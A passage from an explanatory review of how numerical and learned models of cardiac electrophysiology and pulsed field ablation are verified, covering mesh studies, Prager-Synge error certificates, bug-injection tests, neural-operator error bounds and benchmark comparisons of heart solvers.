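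The method of manufactured solutions can reveal programming errors. The developer starts with an answer and works backwards to a problem that has it. For the monodomain equation, the developer picks a formula for the voltage V, substitutes it into the equation, and treats the difference between the two sides as an artificial stimulus current I_stim. The gating variables need extra terms of their own. With these additions, the chosen formula is the exact solution, so the developer can measure the solver's error directly. With linear elements and short enough time steps, halving the element size should cut the average voltage error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code probably contains a mistake.

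If a developer misremembers the equation and derives the stimulus from the same wrong version, this test will still give a perfect result. The chosen formula is also usually smooth, so the test does not show how fine a mesh the sharp front of a real wave needs.

A mesh study addresses that by solving the actual case on three meshes, each with elements half the size of the last. Call the results f₃ (coarse), f₂ and f₁ (fine). The engineer calculates:

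R = (f₂ − f₁)/(f₃ − f₂)  and  p = log₂(1/R)

R measures how quickly the changes are shrinking, and p is the observed order of convergence. If the error keeps falling at this rate, the finest-grid result, f₁, is off by about (f₂ − f₁)/(2ᵖ − 1). The grid convergence index is the size of this estimate multiplied by a safety factor, commonly 1.25, and it gives the width of the error band on either side of f₁.

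Suppose the wave in the patient's ventricle takes 112, 103 and 100.75 milliseconds on the three meshes (invented numbers again). The changes are 9 and 2.25 milliseconds, so R is 0.25 and p is 2. The estimated remaining error is 0.75 milliseconds, and the safety factor gives a band from about 99.8 to 101.7 milliseconds. If R were above 1, the changes would be growing, and the engineer should not use the formula.

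The band is an estimate and can miss the true value. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) gives an example in which FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, computes the electrical impedance of an ablation electrode. Dovelos had already proved the true value to within two millionths of an ohm. Quadratic elements should have given an order of about 4, but the mesh was too coarse near the electrode's edge and the observed order was 1.09. With a safety factor of 1.25, the band ended at 93.9499 ohms, just below the true value of 93.9503. A factor of 3 would have widened the band enough to include it. Patrick Roache, who devised the index, reserves 1.25 for cases where the observed order matches the theoretical one, so an expert would probably have chosen the larger factor, but an automated pipeline might not have.

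According to Galappaththige and colleagues, heart modellers often do no verification of this kind for patient-specific models, or do one mesh study and use its result for every patient. A clinical tool could run a mesh study automatically for each new patient, but the researchers knew of none that did.

### Enclosing the true field between two guesses

For some problems, an engineer can bound the error of an approximate solution rather than only estimate it. In 1947, William Prager and John Synge showed how to do this without knowing the exact solution.

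Take the conduction problem again, with an electrode at a fixed voltage, a grounded boundary and some insulating walls. The true current density is σ∇u, leaving out a minus sign. The method needs two guesses:

- v is a potential with the correct voltages on the electrode and the ground. The current it implies may fail to conserve charge.
- F is a current that conserves charge exactly and does not cross the insulating walls. It need not come from any potential.

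Mathematicians call such guesses admissible. Only the true field meets both sets of conditions, so the disagreement between σ∇v and F is a measure of how wrong the guesses are. Define the size of a current X by ‖X‖² = ∫ |X|²/σ, which for a real current is the rate at which it produces heat, and write η for the size of the disagreement. Adding and subtracting the true current gives:

σ∇v − F = (σ∇v − σ∇u) + (σ∇u − F)

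Squaring both sides produces the squares of the two errors and a cross term:

η² = ‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² + 2∫ ∇(v − u)·(σ∇u − F)

Integrating the cross term by parts leaves an integral over the volume and one over the boundary. The volume integral contains the divergence of σ∇u − F, which is zero because both currents conserve charge. On the electrode and the ground, v − u is zero because both potentials have the same voltages there. On the insulating walls, neither current crosses. The whole cross term therefore vanishes, leaving Pythagoras' theorem:

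η² = ‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖²

The engineer can calculate η from v and F alone, and neither error can be larger than η. The true current is also exactly η/2 from the average of the two guesses, which leads to upper and lower limits on the field in any small region.

The same two guesses bound the electrical resistance. For a given voltage, the true potential produces the least heat of all admissible potentials, so v gives a lower limit on the resistance. For a given total current, the true current produces the least heat of all admissible currents, so F gives an upper limit.

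A small case that can be worked out by hand is a square sheet divided into four equal squares, with conductivities 1 and 3 in a chequerboard pattern and one volt applied between the left and right edges. Guessing that v falls evenly from left to right gives 2 units of heat, so the resistance is at least 1/2. Guessing that F consists of equal currents running straight across the two rows gives an upper limit of 2/3. The exact resistance is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Both limits are correct even though the guesses were crude, and better guesses would bring the limits closer together.

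### A lesion depth with a proof

Pulsed field ablation is a newer alternative to burning heart tissue. The doctor applies short, strong electrical pulses through a catheter, and cells die where the field exceeds a lethal threshold. Predicting the lesion therefore means computing a steady electric field, the kind of problem Prager and Synge's theorem covers.

*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, November 2026) used the theorem to check each run separately. The solver returns its two guesses, v and F, as a certificate. A separate program of about 790 lines, the checker, compares them with a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions, and then calculates the limits. It never runs the solver and does not rely on the solver being correct. The certificate stores the current as the curl of another function, which conserves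 charge automatically, even with rounding. The checker also carries a bound on the rounding error through every calculation. A faster version of the checker takes about a tenth of the solver's time.

The main example is a flat-tipped electrode with a radius of 1.25 millimetres, touching heart muscle and surrounded by blood. Dovelos divided the tissue into rings 0.25 millimetres wide and deep, called tiles, and classed each one as proven lethal, proven spared or undecided. At 1,000 volts and a threshold of 700 volts per centimetre, the lesion's depth is proven to be between 3.50 and 3.75 millimetres. Only five of the 768 tiles were undecided.

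The result also holds for a range of tissue properties. At a fixed voltage, the field depends only on the ratio between the conductivities of blood and muscle. The conditions on v and F do not involve conductivity, so a blend of two valid certificates is also valid. By blending 17 of them, Dovelos proved the same depth for every ratio from 1.7 to 3.75. The lethal threshold is also uncertain, and moving it by 100 volts per centimetre either way widens the range of depths to 3.25 to 4.25 millimetres.

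All of this applies only to the stated model. If someone enters the wrong conductivity in the specification, the checker will still certify the answer, even though it solves the wrong problem. The result also applies to the average field in each tile (strictly, the root mean square), so a spared tile can contain points above the threshold. This matters little when judging whether the lesion is deep enough, but more when judging whether it could damage a neighbouring structure.

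Certificates can help explain why two models disagree. For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, Dovelos proved a depth of 2.75 to 3.00 millimetres, while an earlier model by Meckes and colleagues gave 2.28. The proof rules out numerical error in Dovelos's calculation, so the difference must come from the physics, the geometry or an error in the other calculation. The cause is still unknown because Dovelos had to guess some details of the earlier catheter, including its orientation.

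A good mesh study can be much more precise than a certificate. For a tile at the electrode's edge, on a mesh with very small elements near the corners, the mesh study gave the field to about seven digits, while the certified interval extended 0.3% on either side. The certified interval was wider because every tile's interval depends on η, which adds up the error over the whole domain. On a uniform mesh, the changes at the same tile grew with refinement. An engineer who applied the formula anyway would have got 5,690 to 5,727 volts per centimetre, when the true value was between 5,664 and 5,675. The certified interval, 3,306 to 8,027, was correct but too wide to be of much use, though its width does show that the mesh is inadequate.

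### Five bugs and three programs written by language models

A mesh study compares a solver only with itself, so a program that solves the wrong equation can still converge smoothly to the wrong value. Dovelos tested this by putting five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct program for the electrode problem. Each version ran on three meshes and returned a potential, and a separate program supplied the current that the checker also needs. The true impedance is 93.95 ohms.

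| One-line bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Mesh study | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Passed | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Passed | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Conductivities of blood and muscle swapped | 136.7 | Passed | Refuted: must be 88.62–93.98 |
| Factor for the distance from the axis left out | 0.393 | Passed | Refuted: must be 40.34–93.98 |
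| Factor of 2π left out of the current | 590.0 | Passed | Refuted: must be 93.90–93.98 |

All five passed the mesh study, but the checker caught them all. The insulated boundary is the most worrying, because its answer is only about 0.2% from the truth and nobody would notice the error by looking at the number. The checker caught it by comparing the boundary values with the specification, without using the error bound.

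Dovelos points out that a test with a manufactured solution or a careful review of the setup could also have found such bugs. But someone has to remember to do those separately, while the checker can run every time. However, the checker shares its rules for locating boundary points with Dovelos's solver and with the program that supplies the current, so a mistake in those rules would affect all three.

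The other test used programs that language models had written from the same specification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct solver in 88 lines, and the checker certified its impedance to within 0.1%. The five bugs were later added to this program. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote two programs. One crashed but still returned the exit code for success. The other set the electrode's voltage correctly but left it out of the equations for the rest of the mesh, so the potential was zero everywhere else. It reported an impedance about 1.5 million times too small, which also converged as the mesh got finer. The checker found no proof for this figure and classed it as unsupported.

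An engineer would have spotted an impedance that small, but a rough magnitude check would have missed four of the five one-line bugs. Three programs are far too few to estimate how often language models make such mistakes. Dovelos cites a larger test by Song and colleagues in which 39–40% of the generated input files ran but described the wrong equations. Dovelos has also applied the checker to neural networks.

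### Why the bound does not cover a beating heart

The derivation holds only for linear, steady, elliptic problems. Linear here means that the conductivity does not change with the field, and steady means that nothing depends on time. In an elliptic problem, such as conduction, the potential at each point balances the potentials around it. Without these properties, the cross term may not vanish, and the two guesses may no longer enclose the true answer.

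The monodomain equation is time-dependent, and its ionic current depends nonlinearly on the voltage. Near the firing threshold, a small numerical error can determine whether a piece of tissue fires. An engineer could in principle bound the error of a single time step, because the linear system in each step is elliptic. But that error changes the ionic current in the next step. Over the 6,000 steps of a heartbeat, a bound that assumed the worst case at every step would probably be too wide to use.

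Some extensions look feasible. Dovelos notes that a similar bound exists when conductivity rises with the field, as it does in tissue during the pulses. The theorem also works in three dimensions, although the current checker handles only shapes with rotational symmetry. These extensions would make the ablation model more realistic, but they would not cover the wave circling the scar, contracting muscle or flowing blood, all of which are nonlinear and change with time.

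### Eleven heart solvers and one block of tissue

Heart modellers therefore compare their programs with one another. For *Verification of cardiac tissue electrophysiology simulators using an N-version benchmark* (Niederer, Kerfoot and colleagues, 2011), the developers of 11 programs simulated the block of tissue that *svMultiPhysics* later used as a test. They ran each program with three element sizes and three time steps, 99 simulations in all. If all the programs are correct, their answers should approach the same value.

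The earlier range of crossing times, 37.8 to 48.7 milliseconds, comes from the finest setting that all the groups used. The spread remained even after the organisers contacted groups whose results stood out, which uncovered misunderstandings and programming errors, including an input in the wrong units. Niederer and colleagues found the spread especially concerning for studies of arrhythmia, where small errors can grow.

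Three of the groups then halved the element size again, to 0.05 millimetres, and used a shorter time step. Their programs gave 42.53, 42.76 and 43.18 milliseconds. These programs use different numerical methods, so the agreement is good evidence that the true value is around 42.5 to 43, but it is not proof, because all three could share an error. Against that range, several of the original answers were more than 10% off, although their 0.1-millimetre elements are finer than many studies use.

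Coarser meshes gave much worse results. With elements of 0.5 millimetres, the wave arrived about three times too late in most of the programs. *From bits to bedside* sets its general limit at that same size, so an engineer who relied on this limit alone could get a badly wrong answer. Two programs did far better on coarse meshes, seemingly mainly because they avoided mass lumping, a shortcut that replaces the matrix M with a diagonal one to save time. According to *N-version benchmark of cardiac tissue electrophysiology*, a tutorial for openCARP, one of today's main heart solvers, this shortcut caused the largest inaccuracies among the finite element programs. Two solvers that both converge in theory can still give very different answers on a mesh that is practical to run.

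The 2011 benchmark is still the standard test. *TorchCor* (2025) uses it to verify a solver of the same name for graphics processors. De Lima, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Open Cardiac Electrophysiology Simulators*, ran it on two open-source solvers, openCARP and MonoAlg3D, and found that the results with elements of 0.1 and 0.05 millimetres agreed closely. They also compared the two solvers on a realistic pair of ventricles, where the voltage maps looked alike. This comparison is weaker evidence because they judged the maps by eye and one mesh had elements averaging one millimetre.

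The wave in *svMultiPhysics* arrives 5 or 6% too early compared with the refined value of 42.5 to 43 milliseconds. Its arrival time rises towards that value as the mesh gets finer, from 38.42 to 40.25 milliseconds, so the program may well be correct and only need a finer mesh. Developers who use the benchmark should compare their results with the refined value rather than the original range.

Agreement is harder to establish for the heart's mechanics. For *A software benchmark for cardiac elastodynamics* (Aróstica, Nolte and colleagues, 2025), nine research groups simulated the contraction of idealised hearts. For a single ventricle, the movements they computed differed by less than 0.5 millimetres, although the groups could see each other's results in that round. With two ventricles, switching from quadratic to linear elements changed some movements by more than 5 millimetres. The differences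 might disappear on finer meshes, but Aróstica and colleagues did no detailed convergence analysis and acknowledge that it is difficult to say which answer is the reference.

Everyday heart simulations rely on this kind of evidence. *Female anatomies disguise ECG abnormalities following myocardial infarction* (2025) reports 8,600 simulated ECGs from 1,720 heart anatomies. To support its use of the solver MonoAlg3D, the study cites earlier comparisons with other solvers, on a block of tissue and on a whole ventricle, and an analysis of how the wave speed converges. This is reasonable support for a research study, but it does not prove a limit on the error in any of the ECGs.

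## What can be proved about a learned model's answer

Suppose a network predicts that an electrical wave takes 100 milliseconds to cross a patient's ventricle, and the doctor asks how far off that could be. The developer might have a theorem that an accurate network of this kind exists, an error rate measured on other hearts, or a proven limit on the error in this prediction. Only the proven limit would give the same kind of guarantee as a certified result from a solver. Researchers can now prove such limits for some learned models, but only for problems much simpler than simulating a heartbeat.

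### An accurate network exists, but training may not find it

An approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can reach any desired accuracy. De Ryck and colleagues proved one for networks that use the tanh function, which can match a sufficiently smooth solution along with its slopes and curvatures. Kovachki and colleagues proved one for Fourier neural operators, a common kind of neural operator, and also worked out how large the network has to be.

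Like the convergence theory for finite elements, these theorems describe how good an answer the method can represent. But for steady conduction, a finite element solver finds the best answer on its mesh by solving a linear system. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps and can produce a poor network even when a good one exists.

*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) describes proofs that no algorithm can reliably get closer to the optimum than a certain threshold for some classes of optimisation problem, including fairly simple ones. The proofs apply when the computer has only approximate input numbers, however precise they are. A randomised algorithm does not help, because its chance of success is at most one half. These are worst-case results about classes of problems, so they do not show that training will fail for a particular heart model,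 but a developer cannot assume it succeeded and has to check the finished network.

### Right nine times in ten

Most developers check a network on test cases kept out of training. A conformal interval uses those test errors to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose a developer sets aside 24 simulated hearts, runs the solver and the network on each, and sorts the 24 errors by size. For a 90% interval, the 23rd smallest error becomes the half-width for every later patient. If a new heart comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 25 places in the ranking. The interval therefore has at least a 23 in 25 chance, or 92%, of containing the solver's answer.

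This guarantee requires no knowledge of the equation or the network, but it holds only on average over patients. If 8% of the hearts had large scars, the interval could be wrong for every one of them and right for all the others, and the stated rate would still be correct. Dovelos cites proofs that no method can guarantee the stated rate for each input without further assumptions. The guarantee also fails if the new patient comes from a different population.

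Another approach is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty at each point. In *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (Lorenzon and Regazzoni, 2026), the computer multiplies the network's internal values by random numbers, repeats the prediction many times and uses the spread of the answers. Ordinary dropout, the older version of this idea, draws the random numbers independently. Lorenzon and Regazzoni train a second network to reshape them, so that they can depend on one another. The two networks learn together by minimising a score:

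average distance from the answers to the truth − ½ × average distance between pairs of answers

The second term rewards spread only when the answers are off target. If the answers follow a bell curve whose centre is wrong by 1 unit, a standard deviation of about 1.2 units gives the best score. If the centre is exactly right, the best standard deviation is zero.

The main test used the Ginzburg–Landau equation, which describes a material changing phase. The method's 90% intervals contained the true value 90.5% of the time. Ordinary dropout's intervals were about 2.5 times as wide but contained it 87.5% of the time. The method's spread was also larger where its errors were larger. Like the monodomain equation, the Ginzburg–Landau equation combines diffusion with a nonlinear reaction, but the network learned only the final resting states, not a moving wave. Lorenzon and Regazzoni did not test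 the method on heart data. Even if it worked as well there, a 90% interval would miss the true value for some patients, with no sign of which ones.

### Turning a mismatch into an error bound

A mesh study cannot supply the missing limit because a trained network has no mesh to refine. The developer can enlarge the network or add training data, but that produces a different model, and no equivalent of the observed order of convergence predicts how much better it should be.

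However, anyone who knows the equation can substitute the network's answer into it and measure the mismatch, called the residual, which physics-informed training tries to reduce. A small residual does not by itself mean a small error. Bounding the error also requires a stability estimate, which limits how large the error can be for a given residual.

The simplest example is the equation −u″ = a on a line of length L, with u fixed at both ends. Let v be the network's answer and r = −v″ − a its residual. Subtracting the true equation gives −(v − u)″ = r. If r never exceeds ε in size and v is correct at the ends, then:

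|v − u| ≤ ε x(L − x)/2 ≤ εL²/8

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) applied this estimate to a neural operator in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*. On a line of length 1, the residual was at most 0.1105, which allows an error of up to 0.0138. Adding the mismatch at the ends gave a proven limit of 0.0162, while the actual error was 0.0031.

The residual has to be small everywhere, including between the points where a computer evaluates it. In an example from Hsiang and colleagues, two inputs agree at all eight grid points but differ by up to 0.2 between those points, so the operator's outputs should differ by 0.1 everywhere. A check at the grid points would show no difference. In a heart, the missed detail could be a thin strand of living muscle running through a scar.

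Their method carries upper and lower limits through every layer of the network and also limits the slopes, so it covers the gaps between grid points. It needs the network's weights, which a company may not want to share, and it does not yet account for every rounding error. The limits were much looser for other equations:

| Equation | Actual error | Proven limit | Limit ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
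| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0031 | 0.016 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0049 | 0.37 | 76 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 0.00070 | 18 | 26,000 |
| Burgers, nonlinear and time-dependent | 0.0024 | 1.02 | 430 |

The figures for Burgers are root mean squares, and the others are maximum errors. The method determined each residual to within 0.004, so nearly all of the looseness comes from the stability estimates, which assume the worst case. The Helmholtz equation has the worst ratio, even though it is linear, because near resonance a small residual can accompany a large error.

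A proven limit on a network's output is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on its error. Hsiang and colleagues proved that a weather network with 572.5 million parameters predicted no more than 47.24°C anywhere in California on one July afternoon. The proof covers only the prediction, so it would hold even if the real temperature had been ten degrees higher.

Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, do not need the weights. They treat the model as a black box that returns a value at any point, so their method also suits commercial software. They bound the error from both sides:

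c‖r‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ ≤ C‖r‖

The lower limit shows how much the upper one might overstate the error. The equation must have a unique solution that changes only slightly when its inputs do, and the user must know c and C. For steady conduction with fixed boundary voltages, C can be one over the lowest conductivity in the tissue. Calculating ‖r‖ is harder because it takes an extra solve. Ernst and colleagues avoid meshing a complicated shape, such as a heart, by placing it inside a simple box and doing the extra solve there. That solve is approximate, so in practice the limits are not quite fully proved. The method covers steady elliptic problems and linear problems in which something, such as heat, spreads over time.

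Haugen and colleagues extended this to time-dependent problems. They trained physics-informed networks to solve the heat and wave equations in one, two and three dimensions, then divided space and time into small boxes and bounded how much the residual could vary inside each. The three-dimensional wave equation required a billion boxes. For a wave whose initial displacement peaked at 1, they proved that a combined measure of the errors in its slopes and rates of change was at most 0.04. A network's answer to a time-dependent problem can therefore come with a useful guarantee, but both equations are linear and the method requires access to the network's weights.

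### Bounds on a network's electric field

The Prager-Synge theorem needs no stability constants because it compares two guesses at the same field. Dovelos used it to check learned models of the ablation electrode, with the same checker that had caught the five bugs. The network replaces the solver and supplies the two guesses, a potential and a current.

The first two models were reduced-order networks. One takes only the ratio between the conductivities of blood and muscle as input. Dovelos solved the problem for 17 ratios between 1.7 and 3.75, extracted six patterns for each of the two fields, and trained a small network to predict how much of each pattern to use. The other model also takes the electrode's length, from 2.5 to 3.5 millimetres, and uses 64 solutions and 12 patterns per field. A weighted sum of the current patterns still conserves charge, and Dovelos set the boundary values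 exactly, so even a poor prediction gives the checker two valid guesses.

Dovelos tested 18 cases inside the training range and 14 outside it. All 32 certified intervals contained the true impedance. They were at most 0.0021% wide inside the range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%, calibrated on separate cases from the training range, contained the true impedance in 17 of the 18 cases inside the range and none of the 14 outside it. Outside the range, the errors were at least nine times the half-width of the conformal intervals.

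Some of the cases outside the training data were extreme, such as a conductivity ratio of 10, and the conformal guarantee does not cover them. But the conformal intervals did not widen for these cases, so the user would have had no warning, whereas the certified intervals did widen. A clinic could therefore run the solver whenever a certified interval was too wide, without having to decide whether the patient resembled the training data.

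Narrow limits on the impedance were not always enough to answer the medical question. With the two-input model, the certificate gave both an upper and a lower limit on the lesion's depth in only 6 of the 12 cases inside the training range. As with the conventional solver, the limits on the field in each small region were much wider than the limits on the impedance.

The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. That number was off by up to 0.9% inside the range and by 19% to 140% outside it, and the checker refuted it in all 12 tests. The impedance calculated from the predicted fields was far more accurate. If a model returned only the number, there would be no fields to check, so developers have a reason to output the whole field even when the doctor needs one value.

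Exact charge conservation mattered. A related method accepts a current that conserves charge only approximately and adds a penalty for the error. When Dovelos tried this with a current obtained by simple averaging, the penalty near the electrode's edge was so large that the method gave no upper limit on the impedance, even for the conventional solver's own solution. A more carefully constructed current would do better.

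### A tenth of a millivolt across a nanometre

A neural operator is more flexible than a reduced-order network because it can output any field, not just a mixture of a few patterns. Dovelos trained a Fourier neural operator on the same 64 solutions. Each layer splits the field into waves of different frequencies, multiplies a limited number of them by learned weights, and adds them back together. The operator predicted both fields at every node of the checker's grid.

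The learned model did well by the usual measure. With 1 volt on the electrode, its median error in one test was 0.36 millivolts and its largest was 9 millivolts. Yet the certified intervals inside the training range, though valid, were too wide to be useful, at 1,000 to 3,500 times the impedance.

The cause was the shape of the grid. The field changes very sharply at the electrode's corners, so the grid has cells as thin as 1 nanometre there. Because its lines run straight across the whole domain, thin cells also appear far from the corners. More than 9,000 cells are thinner than 10 nanometres. The true voltage barely changes across most of them, but the operator predicts each node separately, and its errors on the two sides can differ. If they differ by 0.1 millivolts across 1 nanometre, the result is a spurious field of

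0.0001 V ÷ 0.000000001 m = 100,000 V/m

The lethal threshold of 700 volts per centimetre applies at 1,000 volts, which scales down to 70 volts per metre at 1 volt. The spurious field is about 1,400 times that threshold. The thinness of the cell does not cancel this out, because a voltage difference δ across a thickness h produces heat per unit of area proportional to (δ/h)² × h, or δ²/h. The same 0.1 millivolts therefore produces 250,000 times as much heat across 1 nanometre as across 0.25 millimetres. A single such layer would still give a root-mean-square field of 200 volts per metre when averaged over a tile 0.25 millimetres wide, so a model could predict the voltages very accurately and still get the lesion completely wrong.

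Dovelos then changed the grid, the training and the size of the network:

| Output grid | Training | Width inside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's grid | Voltage error, 64 solutions | 1,000–3,500 times the impedance |
| Checker's grid | Then energy error, 64 solutions | 110–220 times the impedance |
| Triangles | Voltage error, no retraining | 2.8–5.1% |
| Triangles | Then energy error, 64 solutions | 0.89–1.37% |
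| Triangles | Then energy error, 256 solutions | 0.93–1.30% |
| Triangles | As above, with twice as many frequencies in each direction | 0.57–0.84% |

The checker bounds the energy error, which measures the heat that the error in the field would produce. Training the model on this error helped little while the thin cells remained. The largest improvement came from moving the output to a mesh of 12,911 triangles that are tiny only at the electrode's corners. The last version met Dovelos's target of 1% in all 12 cases, although on this small problem a certified prediction was barely faster than a certified solve.

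Four times as much training data made almost no difference, which illustrates why a developer cannot substitute a training set for a mesh. Outside the training range, the final version's intervals were still between 0.09 and 42 times as wide as the impedance value. Dovelos trained each version only once and saw the first version's test results before running the larger versions, so the exact widths may differ in a fresh test.

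Another operator, which predicted the voltage on an even grid with a spacing of 0.2 millimetres, also received no useful lower limit. Neither did the conventional solver's solution when Dovelos sampled it on that grid. The grid was too coarse for the field at the electrode's edge, so a better network could not have solved this problem.

### Training on the error that matters

Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, found a similar problem in predicting the stress in solids with holes. Engineers usually train networks to predict how far each point of a part moves, but a part breaks because of stress, which depends on how the movement differs between neighbouring points. A stiff part resists some patterns of movement far more than others, so a tiny error in a pattern it strongly resists can mean a large error in stress.

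A model might make an error of 0.1 in a pattern with stiffness 1 and an error of 0.01 in a pattern with stiffness 10,000. The first adds 0.01 to the squared movement error, and the second adds only 0.0001. Weighted by stiffness, the contributions become 0.01 and 1. Training on movement therefore penalizes the first error a hundred times more, although the second is a hundred times worse for the stress.

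The stiffness-weighted measure is called the energy norm. For a linear solid with stiffness matrix K, load F and true movement u*, the potential energy of a prediction u is Π(u) = ½uᵀKu − Fᵀu, and it satisfies:

Π(u) − Π(u*) = ½(u − u*)ᵀK(u − u*)

The right-hand side is half the squared error in the energy norm. Lowering Π therefore brings the network's answer closer to the true solution in that norm, even if nobody has calculated the true solution.

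Cao and Song trained the same network on 1,024 three-dimensional solids in three ways. With the same solutions, measuring the training error by energy instead of movement cut the median error in the energy norm by a factor of 7.5 and the median stress error by 6.1. Training on Π alone, without any solutions, gave errors only 1.3 times as large as training on solutions with the energy norm. They fixed the comparisons before running them and repeated each with three random starts, so this is fairly strong evidence for problems of this type. However, the networks were not better than established methods. A classical approximation with 495 unknowns was more accurate than the network trained on Π alone by every measure except peak stress. None of the networks worked on a mesh substantially finer than the one it was trained on.

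The energy also provides a quick test of a new prediction. A part that does not move has Π = 0, so a prediction with positive energy is worse than predicting no movement. A user can calculate the energy without knowing the solution, but the test detects only errors of more than 100% in the energy norm. Training in the energy norm makes a good bound more likely, as the ablation results also suggest, but does not provide one.

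### What is missing for a heartbeat

Conventional solvers do not give certified results for a heartbeat either, so it would be unfair to reject learned models for that reason alone. But a solver's user can do a mesh study for the patient in question. A learned model would have an equally good check only if one of these methods worked on the monodomain equation.

The two-guess bound applies to the steady electric field during ablation, but not to a travelling wave. It could probably be extended to calculating the ECG on the skin from heart voltages that a solver has already produced. That problem is mathematically similar to the steady field because the body conducts almost instantly.

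Methods based on the residual can in principle handle time and nonlinearity, but they need a stability estimate, which the ionic current makes very difficult to obtain. Near the firing threshold, two almost equal voltages can separate rapidly. If the fastest rate of separation is λ, then in a simple worst-case estimate an early error grows by a factor of exp(λt). The upstroke takes about a millisecond, so suppose λ is 1 per millisecond. After 10 milliseconds the factor is about 22,000. After a heartbeat of 600 milliseconds it is about 10²⁶⁰, and no network could make its residual small enough to compensate. Real errors grow far less because each piece of tissue spends only a moment in the upstroke, but a proof would need a sharper estimate that accounts for this.

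Hsiang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. They could not put a useful limit on the error, but they could put one on the residual. They fed a network's output back into it for 25 steps. The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps and then jumped to around 100,000 by about the eleventh, while the size of the predicted field still looked moderate. A similar check might show when a learned heart model has stopped satisfying its equation, but not how wrong the arrival time was.

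Energy-norm training does not transfer directly to heart muscle either, because the muscle stiffens as it stretches and the exact link between energy and squared error no longer holds. The dropout method of Lorenzon and Regazzoni assumes nothing about the equation, and a developer could apply it to a whole heartbeat today, but its intervals would be right only on average.

Some learned heart models do not output enough for a residual check. Substituting a prediction into the monodomain equation requires the voltage and every gating variable at every point and time. Zhou and colleagues' atrial network outputs only arrival times, so its developers cannot calculate a monodomain residual for a new patient.

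## Learned heart models tested against conventional solvers

Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on a learned model's error in simulating a heartbeat, so developers measure the error by experiment. They run a conventional solver on many cases, train a network on most of the results, and compare its predictions with the rest. They treat the solver's output as correct, so these experiments measure only how closely the network reproduces it.

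Testing a learned heart model against a conventional solver has a big advantage over testing it on patients, because the solver gives an answer at every point in the heart and researchers can see exactly where the model goes wrong. For electrical activation, average errors are usually a few milliseconds. The largest errors are several times bigger, and some occur in places that matter for treatment.

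### Five milliseconds in the left atrium

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment with the most data, 308,700 simulations of 147 atria. In the latest version of the study, one network trained on all seven pacing sites was off by 5.2 milliseconds on average. Seven networks, each trained on a single site, had an average error of 6.3 milliseconds, so training on waves that start elsewhere evidently helps. These figures come from the larger of two patient groups, 100 people from London. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, after training on the other four.

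They also transferred predictions from the flat grid back to the patients' own meshes. With 80 atria for training and 20 for testing, the mean error was 5 to 6 milliseconds, in atria that took up to 285 milliseconds to activate. The same method did better on left ventricles, which took up to 350 milliseconds to activate. With 900 meshes for training and 106 for testing, the mean error was 2 to 4 milliseconds.

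A doctor has to choose where to burn, so it helps to convert these times into distances. In the benchmark block of Niederer and colleagues, the wave covers the 21.4-millimetre diagonal in about 42.7 milliseconds, or about half a millimetre per millisecond. At that speed, the average error of 5.2 milliseconds corresponds to 2.6 millimetres, about the width of the 2.5-millimetre electrode in Dovelos's ablation example. A burn misplaced by that much would probably still touch its target, but it could leave part of a conducting channel alive.

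The conversion is rough. If every arrival time in the map is 5 milliseconds late, the order of activation does not change and the doctor would choose the same site. Errors that differ between neighbouring points do more harm, because they change the apparent path of the wave. Slow conduction also shortens the distance, so in damaged tissue where the wave travels at a fifth of its normal speed, 5.2 milliseconds corresponds to only half a millimetre.

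The average also doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the worst places. Zhou and colleagues mapped their errors and found patches on some atria where the error exceeded 15 milliseconds, in which time the electrical signal travels 7.5 millimetres at normal speed.

Some of the larger errors come from the way the researchers flattened the atrium. They had to cut its closed surface to spread it onto a square, so points that touch in the heart can end up on opposite edges of the grid, and the network is less accurate along this seam. It is also less accurate around the atrial appendage, a small pouch, and the openings of the pulmonary veins, where anatomy varies a lot between patients. Accuracy near those veins matters because doctors who treat atrial fibrillation often burn the tissue around them. In the ventricles, where the coordinates create no comparable seam, the larger errors are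 near the valves and along the border with the right ventricle, where the researchers had cut the mesh.

### How new the test cases are

An error rate means little unless we know how much the test cases differ from the training cases. The easiest kind of test keeps the same heart and moves the stimulus. In *Learning cardiac activation and repolarization times with operator learning*, Centofanti, Ziarelli and colleagues (2025) did this with a mesh of one human left ventricle. They ran 2,000 monodomain simulations, each with a one-millisecond pulse in a random place, and used 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. The learned models predicted when each point activates and when it repolarises, or returns to rest.

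The study compared a Fourier neural operator with kernel operator learning, which combines the training maps using weights that depend on the distances between stimulus sites. It measured error by dividing the size of the error over the whole map by the size of the true map.

| | Fourier neural operator | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Repolarisation error | 4.9% | 0.5% |
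| Largest errors in an example map | About 8.6 ms | 4 ms |
| Training time | 80–84 minutes | 5 minutes |

The simpler method was clearly better here, but its accuracy depended heavily on the formula for the weights. On a flat square of tissue, the best formulas gave errors of about 0.1% and the others gave 12 to 19%. This hundredfold difference is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes both methods as robust to choices of this kind.

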